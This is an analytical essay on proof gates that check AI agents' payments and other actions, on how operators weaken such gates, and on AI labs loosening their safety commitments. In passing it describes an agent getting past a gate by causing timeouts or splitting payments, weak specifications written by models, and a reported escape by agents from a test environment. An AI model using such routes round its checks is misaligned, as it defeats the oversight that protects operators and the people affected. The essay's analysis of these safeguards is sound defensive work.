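Ciliberto and colleagues say that writing a formal contract that captures what the parties want is "a substantial task". In their travel example, the family and the agency also have to review the evidence that each tool behaves as its model describes, and agree on who is responsible for the remaining assumptions. To reduce this work, they propose reviewed templates and reusable modules, so that one model of a payment tool can be reused in many contracts with different budgets. They also expect AI to remove much of the work of writing specifications and proofs by hand.

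In the *Sapien* experiments, a language model wrote usable policies in a minute or two, without a person checking them. But Tiffany and colleagues then looked for attacks that each policy would allow if an attacker controlled the agent. On the longer tasks, 16 percent of the successful attacks worked because the model had written a looser policy than it could have. For high-stakes actions, somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it means what the operator intended.

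A specification can also be too strict. While auditing their benchmark, Davidovich and colleagues found five automatic checks that required details the tasks did not. One checked for a tool in only one location, which the restrictions had made read-only, so it failed agents that had installed the tool elsewhere. After the researchers corrected the check, the success rate on that task rose from 0 to 80.6 percent. They also wrote new solutions for the 32 tasks whose standard solutions no longer worked, which gives some idea of how much labour it takes to find out what a set of rules permits.

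The world model still needs work after the gate is in use, because tools change. Suppose the hotel service in the travel example starts adding a city tax after the booking. Until somebody updates the model, the agent's proofs will be valid within it but omit the tax, and the family may spend more than its limit of 2,000 euros. A maintainer who does not know the exact tax might allow for up to 10 percent. The gate would then refuse a booking for 1,900 euros because the total could reach 2,090 under the model, even if the real tax is 5 percent and the total is only 1,995.

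People probably notice an overly cautious model much sooner than one that leaves out a charge. The cautious model stops somebody's work and draws a complaint the same day, while the omission causes no trouble until money is missing. If maintainers mainly respond to complaints, their corrections will tend to make the gate more permissive, even if nobody intends to weaken it.

Coverity, which sells a static analysis tool that looks for bugs in a program without running it, found that this kind of upkeep never ended. Bessey and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, explain that they avoided specifications as far as possible to save manual labour. But the tool still had to read customers' code, and every compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) accepted a slightly different version of C. Coverity assigned a full-time team of some of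 its best engineers to these differences, and they were "never done". A gate that covers dozens of outside services would need people to do similar work on its models of those services.

### Reading failed proofs and rescuing stuck tasks

In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, when a proof fails, the agent gets an error message like one from a compiler. Their example session includes plain-language reasons, such as "recipient is not approved", but they added these to help the reader. The original message would come from Lean and might show only which step of the proof failed. To get the task finished, a person would have to work out whether the action was dangerous, the model was out of date or the agent had failed to find a valid proof. Few people know both Lean and the details of, say, a company's refund process.

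Poor explanations make safeguards look worse than they are. Bessey and colleagues report that users typically label an error message false if it confuses them. Coverity sent engineers to potential customers partly to explain the results, so that the customers would not dismiss serious bugs.

The recovery rates from the *Sapien* experiments allow a rough estimate of the labour. If agents recover from 84 percent of the 300 false refusals in the first example, people have to handle the remaining 48. If agents recover from only 31 percent, as on AgentDojo, people have to handle 207. At ten minutes each, that is 8 to 35 hours of work for every 10,000 gated calls. The gate stops 10 unsafe actions in those calls, so stopping each one takes about 1 to 3.5 hours of labour, in addition to the work on the specification.

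Those hours are worth spending if an unsafe action could empty a bank account or delete a company's records. A gate can be worthwhile even if 97 percent of its refusals are wrong, because one unsafe action may do much more harm than one false refusal. But the people who do this work see mostly false refusals, and they may not be the people who would suffer from an accident. If their job is to approve stuck actions by hand, they may also develop approval fatigue and start checking each request less carefully.

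### What made software engineers use checking tools

Software companies have decades of experience with tools that are accurate enough to be useful but still produce false alarms. They usually measure false alarms as a share of all reports. By that measure, the gate in the first example has a false alarm rate of 97 percent, not 3 percent.

Coverity's customers tolerated far fewer false alarms. Pandita (2016), reviewing the company's account, quotes its estimate that a false-alarm rate above 30 percent "easily" causes problems. Pandita adds that an expensive tool needs an influential supporter inside the customer's company, and false alarms give that person's opponents something to use against them. Bessey and colleagues also describe engineers who ran the tool every night but faced no consequences if the code later failed. Many of these engineers judged success only by whether every program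 in the nightly run finished without an error, and they saw Coverity's tool as "just another speed bump".

Whether engineers acted on the warnings depended on more than accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook introduced Infer, another static analysis tool. At first, Infer ran overnight and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to developers. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20 percent of Infer's reports were false. Facebook then had Infer comment on new code during code review. The analysis and its false alarm rate stayed the same, but developers fixed more than 70 percent of the issues. An early Facebook post put the fix rate at around 80 percent.

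The developers explained that an overnight report forced them to put aside their current work and remember an old problem, which might not even be theirs. A comment during review concerned code they were already thinking about. To comment in time, Infer had to finish within about 15 to 20 minutes, because a tool that took an hour could miss the discussion. A proof gate has an advantage here because it responds when the agent acts and still has the relevant information, although a person who picks up the stuck task hours later won't have it.

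Developers could ignore Infer's comments, but nobody can complete an action without satisfying the proof gate. The friction that made Facebook's developers disregard overnight reports would therefore make people respond to a gate in other ways, such as asking for its rules to be changed. Facebook's experience also suggests that people accept more friction when the stakes are higher. Distefano and colleagues say that the company tolerated more false alarms for problems that could affect security or privacy. Its security tool, Zoncolan, detected 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs, and engineers acted on more than 80 percent of its reports.

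Facebook once had to choose between a proof and a deadline. Its researchers were developing a tool to prove that programs contained no data races, which are errors that occur when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one of them changes it. They planned to launch it in a year, but engineers redesigning part of the Android app asked for a fast tool sooner, with reports they could act on. The researchers gave up on proving that races were absent. Instead, they proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool would report only real races. The tool the engineers used had no such guarantee, and it could miss races.

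## How can a proof requirement be weakened while it stays on paper?

A company can keep the rule "no high-stakes action runs without a proof" in its policy for years while gradually weakening it in practice. It can stop classifying some actions as high-stakes, require the proofs to show less, or let some high-stakes actions run without a proof.

Similar versions of most of these changes can be made to the policy gates that companies already use for AI agents and cloud software. The manuals for those gates show that the changes are easy to make, but they don't show how often anyone makes them.

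The examples below use an invented company whose AI agent pays suppliers and refunds customers. At first, every payment above 1,000 euros needs a proof that the company owes the money, that the money goes to the right account and that the month's payments stay within budget.

### Fewer actions in the high-stakes class

The simplest change is to raise the amount above which a payment needs a proof, for example to 5,000 euros. The likely reason is that small payments cause most of the delays and little of the risk. Payments between the old and new thresholds lose their guarantee, and the records show one changed number followed by fewer proofs. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, illustrates how small the edit can be. Its gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against written policies, and in one AWS example a policy lets an agent process refunds only below 500 dollars.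 That number is a cap rather than a threshold for proofs, but changing a threshold would take the same kind of edit. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can set such rules without modifying the agent's code, so its programmers need not be involved.

Some software raises a threshold automatically. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that interrupts an agent when it uses more tool calls or tokens than 95 percent of similar past tasks. After each interruption, the limit rises to 1.5 times its previous value so that the gate does not keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity. After five interruptions, a limit of 17,000 tokens would grow to about 129,000. Limits that the user stated explicitly do not rise this way.

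An operator can also reclassify a whole type of action, such as refunds, as low-stakes, so that it no longer needs proof. The operator would usually argue that a refund only returns money the customer has already paid, but the proof was needed partly to show that. Without it, the agent might refund a purchase twice or send the money to a stranger.

Several people may be able to make this change. The permission policy in *Agentao* (2026), software for running agents, combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current run, rules from the user or host, preset modes and defaults for each tool. In Du and colleagues' system, a language model decides which tools count as changing data or contacting third parties, so a person may never have considered the question. The change appears as a different label, which is easy to miss. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording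 each agent's risk classification and owner, and checking that neither is missing. An agent reclassified from high risk to low would still pass that check.

Exemptions for a particular customer, team or tool usually come from an administrator, often at the request of someone whose work the gate has interrupted. One example involves Gatekeeper, a policy gate for the clusters of machines that run companies' software. Rancher's *OPA Gatekeeper* advises administrators to exempt all of Rancher's own sections of the cluster from their rules, because the rules might otherwise block software that the system needs. The reason is sensible, but the exemption covers some of the most important software in the cluster.

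If the payment company exempts an important customer, the clauses no longer protect that customer's payments, and a fraudster who impersonates the customer can also bypass the gate. The exemption is recorded as a name on a list, and unless the entry includes a reason and an end date, nobody can tell later whether the exemption is still needed. Exception creep occurs when such exemptions multiply until the rule covers little.

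All these changes can also undermine the proofs that remain. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the agent has to consider only states that match what it sees and already satisfy the clauses. This is reasonable as long as every call passes through the gate, because then no earlier call can have broken a clause. But suppose payments below 5,000 euros skip the gate and together exceed the monthly budget. If the agent can see the total, no state both matches what it sees and respects the budget. The claim that every such state leads to a safe result is then trivially true, so the agent could prove any payment safe. If the ungated payments are missing from the records, the proofs start from a total that is too low. A gate with exemptions therefore needs an additional check that the clauses still hold.

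### Proofs that show less

*FCP* (2026), a framework for verifying AI-generated work, writes a requirement as *A* ⇒ *φ*, meaning that the property *φ* holds for as long as the assumptions *A* have held. Someone who wants easier proofs can weaken *φ* or add to *A*. In a proof gate, the specification provides *φ* and the world model provides most of *A*. *FCP* calls certifying a requirement "false assurance" when the work fails the correct version of *A* ⇒ *φ*.

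The people who maintain the specification can weaken *φ* by removing a clause, perhaps because it makes too many proofs fail or seems to duplicate another clause. If they remove the requirement that an invoice be unpaid, the agent can produce a valid proof for paying it a second time. The removal shows up as an edit to formal code that few managers can read, while the gate's statistics improve because more proofs succeed.

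A verifier checks a program only against its specification, so it cannot detect that the specification fails to express what was intended. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy. In the part of the study that used Dafny, a language for verified programs, every specification that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

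AI models often write specifications that are too weak, even when nobody has decided to loosen the requirement. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model that wrote Dafny programs. In 60 the specification was too weak, in 51 it could not be verified, and in only 4 it was trivial. A reviewer who looks only for trivial specifications would miss most of the weak ones. Larger models make similar mistakes. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to state that two numbers have no common factor, but required only that they are not both even, which allows 3 and 6. Rashie warns that an attacker can also get a forbidden trade proved compliant by misleading the AI that translates trading rules into Lean.

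A clause can stop protecting anything without being edited. Suppose two people must approve any payment marked "urgent", and staff stop using the mark. Every payment then satisfies the clause without needing two approvals. Specialists call this vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that formal verification tools have long been able to detect it, but that the hand-written gates around AI agents have no comparable check.

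Adding to *A* means assuming more in the world model. For example, if the payment model allows for a 2 percent surcharge that the provider has never added, a maintainer might remove that allowance to avoid refusals near the budget limit. Whether the company really stays within its budget then depends on whether the provider adds the surcharge.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest labelling each condition behind a guarantee as proved, a named party's responsibility, a risk someone is working to reduce, or an accepted risk. These labels would clearly record this change, because the surcharge would move to a different category. Otherwise, the only sign is that the model lists fewer possible outcomes.

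Kang and Kim describe a case in which one such assumption was false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of the environment had assumed that its package registry only fetched software packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on this assumption would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. There was no proof requirement in this case, so nobody had loosened one.

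### Actions that run without a proof

An operator can also set the gate to let an action run if nobody finds a proof in time. The engineers who operate the gate can usually do this, because salaries and suppliers still have to be paid when the prover is slow or broken.

In existing gates, this is an ordinary setting. Gatekeeper's failure policy determines what happens when the checker is unavailable. Red Hat documents "Ignore" as the default and tells administrators who want to enforce their rules to choose "Fail". AWS's Automated Reasoning checks feature uses logic to compare an AI model's answers with written rules. It returns "too complex" when the analysis would exceed its time limit, as AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains. *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* adds that the feature never blocks anything itself, so the customer's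 application determines what happens next. AWS's sample code ranks "too complex" among the worst results, but an application could just as easily treat it as permission.

This setting removes more protection from a proof gate than it seems to. The agent conducts the search for a proof, so it can cause a timeout by not searching. The gate then only delays the actions it was supposed to prevent. The log should show which actions ran after a timeout, but only if it records them separately from actions with an accepted proof. Some omissions are harder to detect. If a developer forgets to mark the text that AWS's feature should check, the request succeeds without an error, and the only sign that nothing was checked is a usage count of zero.

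An operator can also weaken the requirement by accepting something other than a proof. The team that runs the gate can let it accept a classifier's score, usually because the classifier answers quickly. A supervisor with override rights can let a manager's approval replace the proof for a single payment, usually because a person can see the payment is fine. The operator then loses a guarantee about every modelled outcome and relies instead on a measured error rate or on one person's judgement, which approval fatigue can make less reliable.

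Statistics may hide this change, because one gate can apply both kinds of rule. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes how the company began evaluating its content filter results in the same gateway as exact rules in June 2026. A report that 100 percent of actions "passed policy" would not show how many had passed an exact rule and how many had only scored below a limit.

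*aiAuthZ* (2026) adds every decision to an audit log and keeps the rules and signing keys on a system the agent cannot access, so the agent cannot forge an approval. Such a log records who approved a payment, but not how carefully they reviewed it.

Finally, the operator can leave the gate in a trial mode that records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This is a sensible way to start. Rashie's plan begins with a "shadow mode", in which the system checks trades after they happen and staff compare its results with human reviews. Open Policy Agent, the project behind Gatekeeper, offers a similar "dry run".

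AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how administrators can put a single policy or the whole gate into trial mode, and can return an active policy to it at any time. The policy keeps its name and definition. The setting for the whole gate is stored separately, so when the gate is in trial mode, an auditor who checks only the list of policies can see each one marked "ACTIVE" and miss that none can block anything.

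Trial mode removes the entire guarantee but provides the most useful record, a count of the decisions that enforcement would have changed. According to AWS, a sustained count of zero indicates that enforcement will not block current traffic. A proof gate might never reach zero, because at the 3 percent false refusal rate used earlier, it would produce about 310 changed decisions per 10,000 calls. An operator who waits for zero could therefore stay in trial mode indefinitely, or reach zero by weakening the specification.

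### How 1,000 payments become 70

Suppose the company's agent makes 1,000 payments above 1,000 euros in a month, totalling 5.96 million euros. Of these, 780 are below 5,000 euros and average 2,000, while 220 are above 5,000 and average 20,000. The company first raises the threshold to 5,000 euros. It then reclassifies refunds, which removes 90 of the remaining payments, and finally exempts a customer with 60 payments. The refunds and the customer's payments also average 20,000 euros.

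Coverage is the share of high-stakes actions, by number or by value, that pass through the gate. The table uses the original 1,000 payments as the high-stakes class throughout.

| Situation | Payments gated | Value gated | Coverage by number | Coverage by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1,000 | €5.96 million | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold raised to 5,000 euros | 220 | €4.40 million | 22% | 74% |
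| Refunds reclassified | 130 | €2.60 million | 13% | 44% |
| One customer exempted | 70 | €1.40 million | 7% | 23% |

The higher threshold removes 780 payments from the proof requirement, but only about a quarter of the value. The next two changes affect 150 payments and remove half of the original value. A company that tracks only the number of proofs would worry more about the higher threshold than about the two changes that remove more value.

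The company could also report much better figures by calculating coverage with its current definition of "high-stakes". Coverage then stays at 100 percent after the company raises the threshold and reclassifies refunds, because the payments it removed no longer count. Coverage falls to 54 percent (70 of 130) after the exemption, but returns to 100 percent if the company treats exempt payments as outside the class. A useful measure of coverage therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as the rule on the day the gate went into service.

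Coverage by value treats all euros as equally at risk, although a payment to a new supplier is probably more dangerous than the monthly rent. It also overstates protection if gated payments can run without a full proof. If the gate lets seven of the remaining 70 payments run after a timeout, coverage by number falls to 6.3 percent, and if someone returns the gate to trial mode, it falls to zero.

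### Splitting a payment

An agent can avoid a proof requirement without any change to the rules by splitting a large action into ones small enough to need no proof. If payments of up to 1,000 euros need no proof, an agent can send 20,000 euros in 20 payments. Raising the threshold to 5,000 euros makes splitting easier, because four payments are then enough.

The agent may keep payments under the threshold without intending to deceive anyone, because it has found that large payments take longer or fail and smaller ones go through. A supplier might also start sending several small invoices because the company pays them sooner. The evidence is in the payment records, where several payments just under the threshold go to the same recipient within a short time. Nothing appears in the change history because nobody has changed a rule.

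Splitting works because the rule applies to each action separately. Du and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve money, in which a hidden instruction makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Their system therefore distinguishes a limit on each action from a limit on the total. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract also limits the total budget, so splitting a booking gains nothing as long as every booking passes through the gate. If small payments skip the gate, they must still count toward the total.

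European payment regulators anticipated this problem. A payment provider may skip the stronger identity check for an online payment of up to 30 euros only if the payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.

A limit on the total doesn't settle what counts toward it. One bank asked the European Banking Authority whether these limits apply to a whole account or to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count together. The same question arises with agents, because several can share a task. If each of four payment agents has its own limit of 5,000 euros, together they can send 20,000. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) includes a sample rule that requires approval when more than five agents or users write to the same storage within 24 hours and read each other's data, unless the storage is meant for collaboration.

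### Telling a correction from a loss of protection

Loosening a proof requirement is sometimes justified, because most of a gate's refusals may be mistakes and specifications can be too strict. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote such a complicated specification for one problem that it rejected correct solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 found a simpler one that worked. A change is justified if it lets safe actions through and still stops unsafe ones. To check this, an operator needs evidence about the specific actions the change would allow.

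The operator can first look for payments that the old rule refused and the new one accepts. If a prover shows that there are none, the change has not loosened the rule. If the proof fails, the rule may or may not have been loosened. *DafnyCert* (2026) notes that an earlier checker could prove a specification strong but could not establish that one was weak, and argues for evidence that others can verify independently. Here, that evidence would be a specific payment that only the new rule accepts, such as a second payment of the same invoice. The tool in *claimcheck* could help managers judge the edit, because it has an AI model describe the specification in plain English without seeing what the author intended.

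Next, someone has to decide whether the released payments are safe. To choose a classifier's threshold, AWS recommends testing on examples that people have labelled harmless or malicious or, if there are none, labelling a sample of real traffic. An operator could do the same with a random sample of refused payments. The people who label them should not be responsible for getting the payments out on time.

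A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of *n* independent payments was harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. The table applies this limit to the example, assuming that someone has checked every payment and found none harmful, and that a harmful payment loses its full value.

| Payments released | Number checked | Highest plausible rate of harmful payments | Average loss per payment at that rate |
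|---|---|---|---|
| Below the new threshold | 780 | 0.4% | €8 |
| Refunds | 90 | 3.3% | €667 |
| One customer's payments | 60 | 5% | €1,000 |

Keeping the gate may cost much less. If it wrongly refuses 3 percent of payments and each refusal takes ten minutes of staff time, the average is 18 seconds per payment, or 30 cents at 60 euros an hour. This excludes the cost of searching for proofs and any harm from delays. The company would need a clean record of about 20,000 small payments to lower the limit on its possible loss to 30 cents per payment. The real losses may be far below these limits, but the company cannot establish that from the record alone.

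Past payments may also be a poor guide to what happens after the change. The gate was working when the agent made them, so it may have blocked harmful payments or discouraged people from attempting fraud. Once fraudsters learn that refunds no longer need a proof, they have a reason to target refunds.

Better evidence would be another safeguard that does the same job. If the bank's system can return money only to the card that paid, and never more than the original amount, proving those two facts adds little. The company could then drop them from the refund proofs and still require the agent to prove that the refund is due. The customer's exemption is harder to defend in this way. The customer may be important and dislike delays, but that is not evidence that the agent's payments to that customer are safe.

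## Why would a company loosen a requirement it believes in?

A company can save money by weakening a proof requirement even if it believes the requirement prevents more harm than it costs. The company pays for all the delay and extra work the requirement causes, but other people may bear most of the damage when an agent does something unsafe. Long periods without accidents also make the requirement look unnecessary, and competition from rivals without one makes it more expensive to keep.

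### When a gate pays for itself

Let *q* be the chance that a call is unsafe, *L* the loss if an unsafe call runs, *s* the share of that loss that the operator bears, and *c* the friction per call. If the gate stops every unsafe call, the operator gains from it only if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one call in 100,000 is unsafe and causes a loss of 2 million dollars, so the average loss without the gate is 20 dollars per call. Suppose also that the gate's friction, which covers proof searches, staff time and work lost to false refusals, is 5 dollars per call. An operator who bears the whole loss should keep the gate, because it pays 5 dollars to avoid 20. If the operator bears only a fifth of the loss, it pays 5 dollars to avoid 4 and saves money by removing the gate, even though the gate still saves society as a whole 15 dollars per call. At 12,000 calls a year, removing the gate saves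 that operator an average of 12,000 dollars a year and costs everyone else 192,000.

An operator with only 400,000 dollars in assets can't pay more than a fifth of a 2 million dollar loss, whatever a court decides. An operator's share of the loss also falls when a contract limits its liability or when victims can't show which company's agent harmed them. The share can also be greater than 1, because an accident may drive away customers or bring in regulators, and so cost the operator more than the damage itself.

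The person who decides may bear even less of the loss than the company does. The head of a payments team sees the friction from a proof requirement in every month's results, while the company's general funds would probably pay for an accident, perhaps after that person has changed jobs. So a team can ask for an exemption that the company would be better off refusing.

The operator can save money without abolishing the gate by applying it to fewer calls. If *q* and *c* are the same for all calls, the gate is worth its cost to the operator only on calls whose possible loss is above *c* / (*q* × *s*). This threshold is 500,000 dollars for an operator who bears the full loss and 2.5 million for one who bears a fifth. The second operator would want to raise its threshold to 2.5 million, and every call between the two figures would lose protection that is worth its cost when the full loss is counted.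 But if better provers cut the friction from 5 dollars to 3, the gate would be worth its cost to both operators on the original 2 million dollar call.

### What a quiet year can show

In practice the operator doesn't know *q* and has to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance that 12,000 calls include no unsafe one is

(1 − 1/100,000)^12,000 ≈ 89%

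So an operator who removes the gate will most likely go a year without an incident and save 60,000 dollars in friction. The chance of five such years in a row is 55 percent. After those five years, the operator has saved 300,000 dollars, and whoever argued for keeping the gate looks overcautious.

By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for released payments, 12,000 calls without an incident show only that the incident rate is below about 1 in 4,000, with 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, the average loss would be 500 dollars per call, a hundred times the friction. The gate costs society more than it saves only if the rate is below 1 in 400,000. To show that it is, the operator would need about 1.2 million calls without an incident, which would take 100 years.

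A year without an incident is only weak evidence of a low incident rate. Suppose a manager thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or practically zero. A year without an incident is almost certain if the rate is practically zero and 89 percent likely if it is 1 in 100,000, so the manager's belief in the higher rate should fall only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

Keeping the gate doesn't give the operator much better information, because at the 3 percent false refusal rate used earlier, it wrongly refuses about 3,000 calls for each unsafe one it stops. Asking other companies doesn't help much either. If 100 operators like this one remove their gates, about 89 will have no accident in the first year. Together, the 100 will save $6 million in friction and lose $24 million to accidents on average, but most of the people a manager could ask will report no accident.

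These figures apply only if unsafe calls are independent of each other. Agents running on the same model may share a weakness, so their failures could come in clusters. For the same average loss, quiet years would then be even more common and bad years would be worse.

### A rival without a gate

Competition raises *c*, because the friction now includes profit lost when customers leave for a faster service. Suppose two similar companies each bear half of any loss. Removing the gate costs each company an average of 10 dollars per call in accidents and saves 5 dollars in friction, so both would keep it. Now suppose that a company with the only gate loses 8 dollars of profit per call to its rival. The table shows what one company gains or loses per call.

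| | Rival keeps its gate | Rival removes its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its gate | −$5 | −$13 |
| Company removes its gate | −$2 | −$10 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is 3 dollars better off without its gate. The rival faces the same choice, so both remove their gates and each loses 10 dollars per call, when each would have lost only 5 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The 8 dollars only moves from one company to the other, so it gives society no reason to want fewer gates.

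The result depends on how many customers leave. If less than 5 dollars of profit per call moves to the rival, both companies do better to keep their gates. If customers prefer a supplier with a gate, competition encourages companies to keep their gates. A rule that binds both companies also removes the problem. OpenAI made this argument in late 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна. The company asked the leading developers to agree on capability thresholds that nobody may cross without showing adequate safeguards, partly so that cautious companies would not be worse off commercially.

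### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how such pressures act on a whole organisation. He pictured its daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the organisation out of business, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Managers seeking savings push the point away from the first boundary, and staff seeking easier ways to do their jobs push it away from the second. Both pushes tend to move it toward the third.

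People notice the first two boundaries every day, in the accounts and in their own tiredness, but they often discover the third only when an accident happens. It can be especially hard to see in a system with several layers of protection, because removing one layer usually has no visible effect. Each department can make a sensible change without knowing which layers the others have already removed. At the invented payment company, the finance team might raise the threshold, the engineers might let payments run after a timeout, and the maintainers might drop a clause, each relying on safeguards that the others were weakening.

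In Rasmussen's account, competitive pressure can make an organisation drift towards unsafe practices even if nobody becomes careless or changes their mind about safety. He argued that this drift, rather than a coincidence of separate errors, led to disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. His account differs from normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see broken rules as normal.

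However, these cases ended in disaster, and organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves are rarely investigated. The model also predicts the direction of drift but not its speed, so almost any accident can be made to fit it. A company that kept an expensive safeguard through a long period without accidents, while its rivals did without one, would be stronger evidence against the model.

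### Promises that depend on rivals

AI laboratories have published safety commitments that take time and money to keep, and several of these came under pressure in 2025 and 2026. They can show how companies treat burdensome rules they wrote themselves, but they cover whole models rather than single actions, and people rather than a proof checker decide whether the company has met them. A change such as Anthropic's to the default approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent, is closer to loosening a gate.

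In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still included the pledge. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

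But a footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made this exception the general approach. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

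Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the general pledge before the pledge had made it fall behind anyone. The argument may well be correct, but it is also the most convenient one for a company that simply wants to keep up, so we can't tell from the text alone how much each motive contributed.

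OpenAI had adopted a similar provision in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the provision as a response to changes at the frontier of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

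OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using the clause, which is a real constraint, and it does not seem to have announced any use so far. The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer could still allow a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and still be ahead. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent that. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

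Both companies argue that a safeguard prevents less harm if a rival is going to cause the harm anyway. In the formula, this lowers the loss that the safeguard avoids rather than raising *c*. The argument makes some sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person can use whichever model is least protected. It makes much less sense for a proof gate on a company's own agent, because the company's payments to fraudsters are just as harmful if a rival's agent pays fraudsters too. The company can still complain that its rivals are faster.

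### Requirements that are hard to meet or measure

Besides competition, Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 cited a political climate hostile to regulation, thresholds that had proved ambiguous, and future requirements that a single company might be unable to meet. For example, the strictest level of security in a report by the research organisation RAND is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

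The ambiguity arose because models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A similar problem affected the threshold for AI that can do the work of a junior researcher. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) stated on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy came out two weeks later.

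Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Keeping the rule but weakening its specification would also have been a less visible way to loosen the requirement. By changing the rule openly, Anthropic at least let outsiders see what it had given up.

The table lists several of its other, narrower changes, with reasons from the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and from the earlier documents.

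| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Comprehensive assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Looser | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by insiders matters little for the threats in question |
| February 2026 | Pledge to pause now depends on competitors | Looser | A single company can't control the overall risk |
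| February 2026 | Public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | More transparency and accountability |
| April 2026 | An independent trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser | The company is growing and some information is very sensitive |

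Each of the looser rules has a plausible reason. But Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first put the security standard into effect. In proof-gate terms, the company added an assumption about attackers just as the requirement began to apply.

Anthropic relaxed rules about what it must do before it trains or releases a model, but strengthened rules about what it must report and who may review the reports. This pattern fits the formula, since reporting usually costs less than waiting. But published reports can make it more expensive to cut corners later, which raises *s*.

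Lawmakers have also loosened a requirement that companies were not ready to meet. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay, it argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

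The EU duties would have applied to every company selling in Europe, so this case differs from that of a company falling behind a less careful rival. It suggests that applying a rule to everyone removes the competition between companies but not the complaint that the rule is too expensive or too early. The postponed duties remain in the law, much as a gate in trial mode keeps its rules but blocks nothing. The same legislation banned some AI-generated sexual images, so the EU did not simply retreat from regulation.

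### Pauses that companies chose

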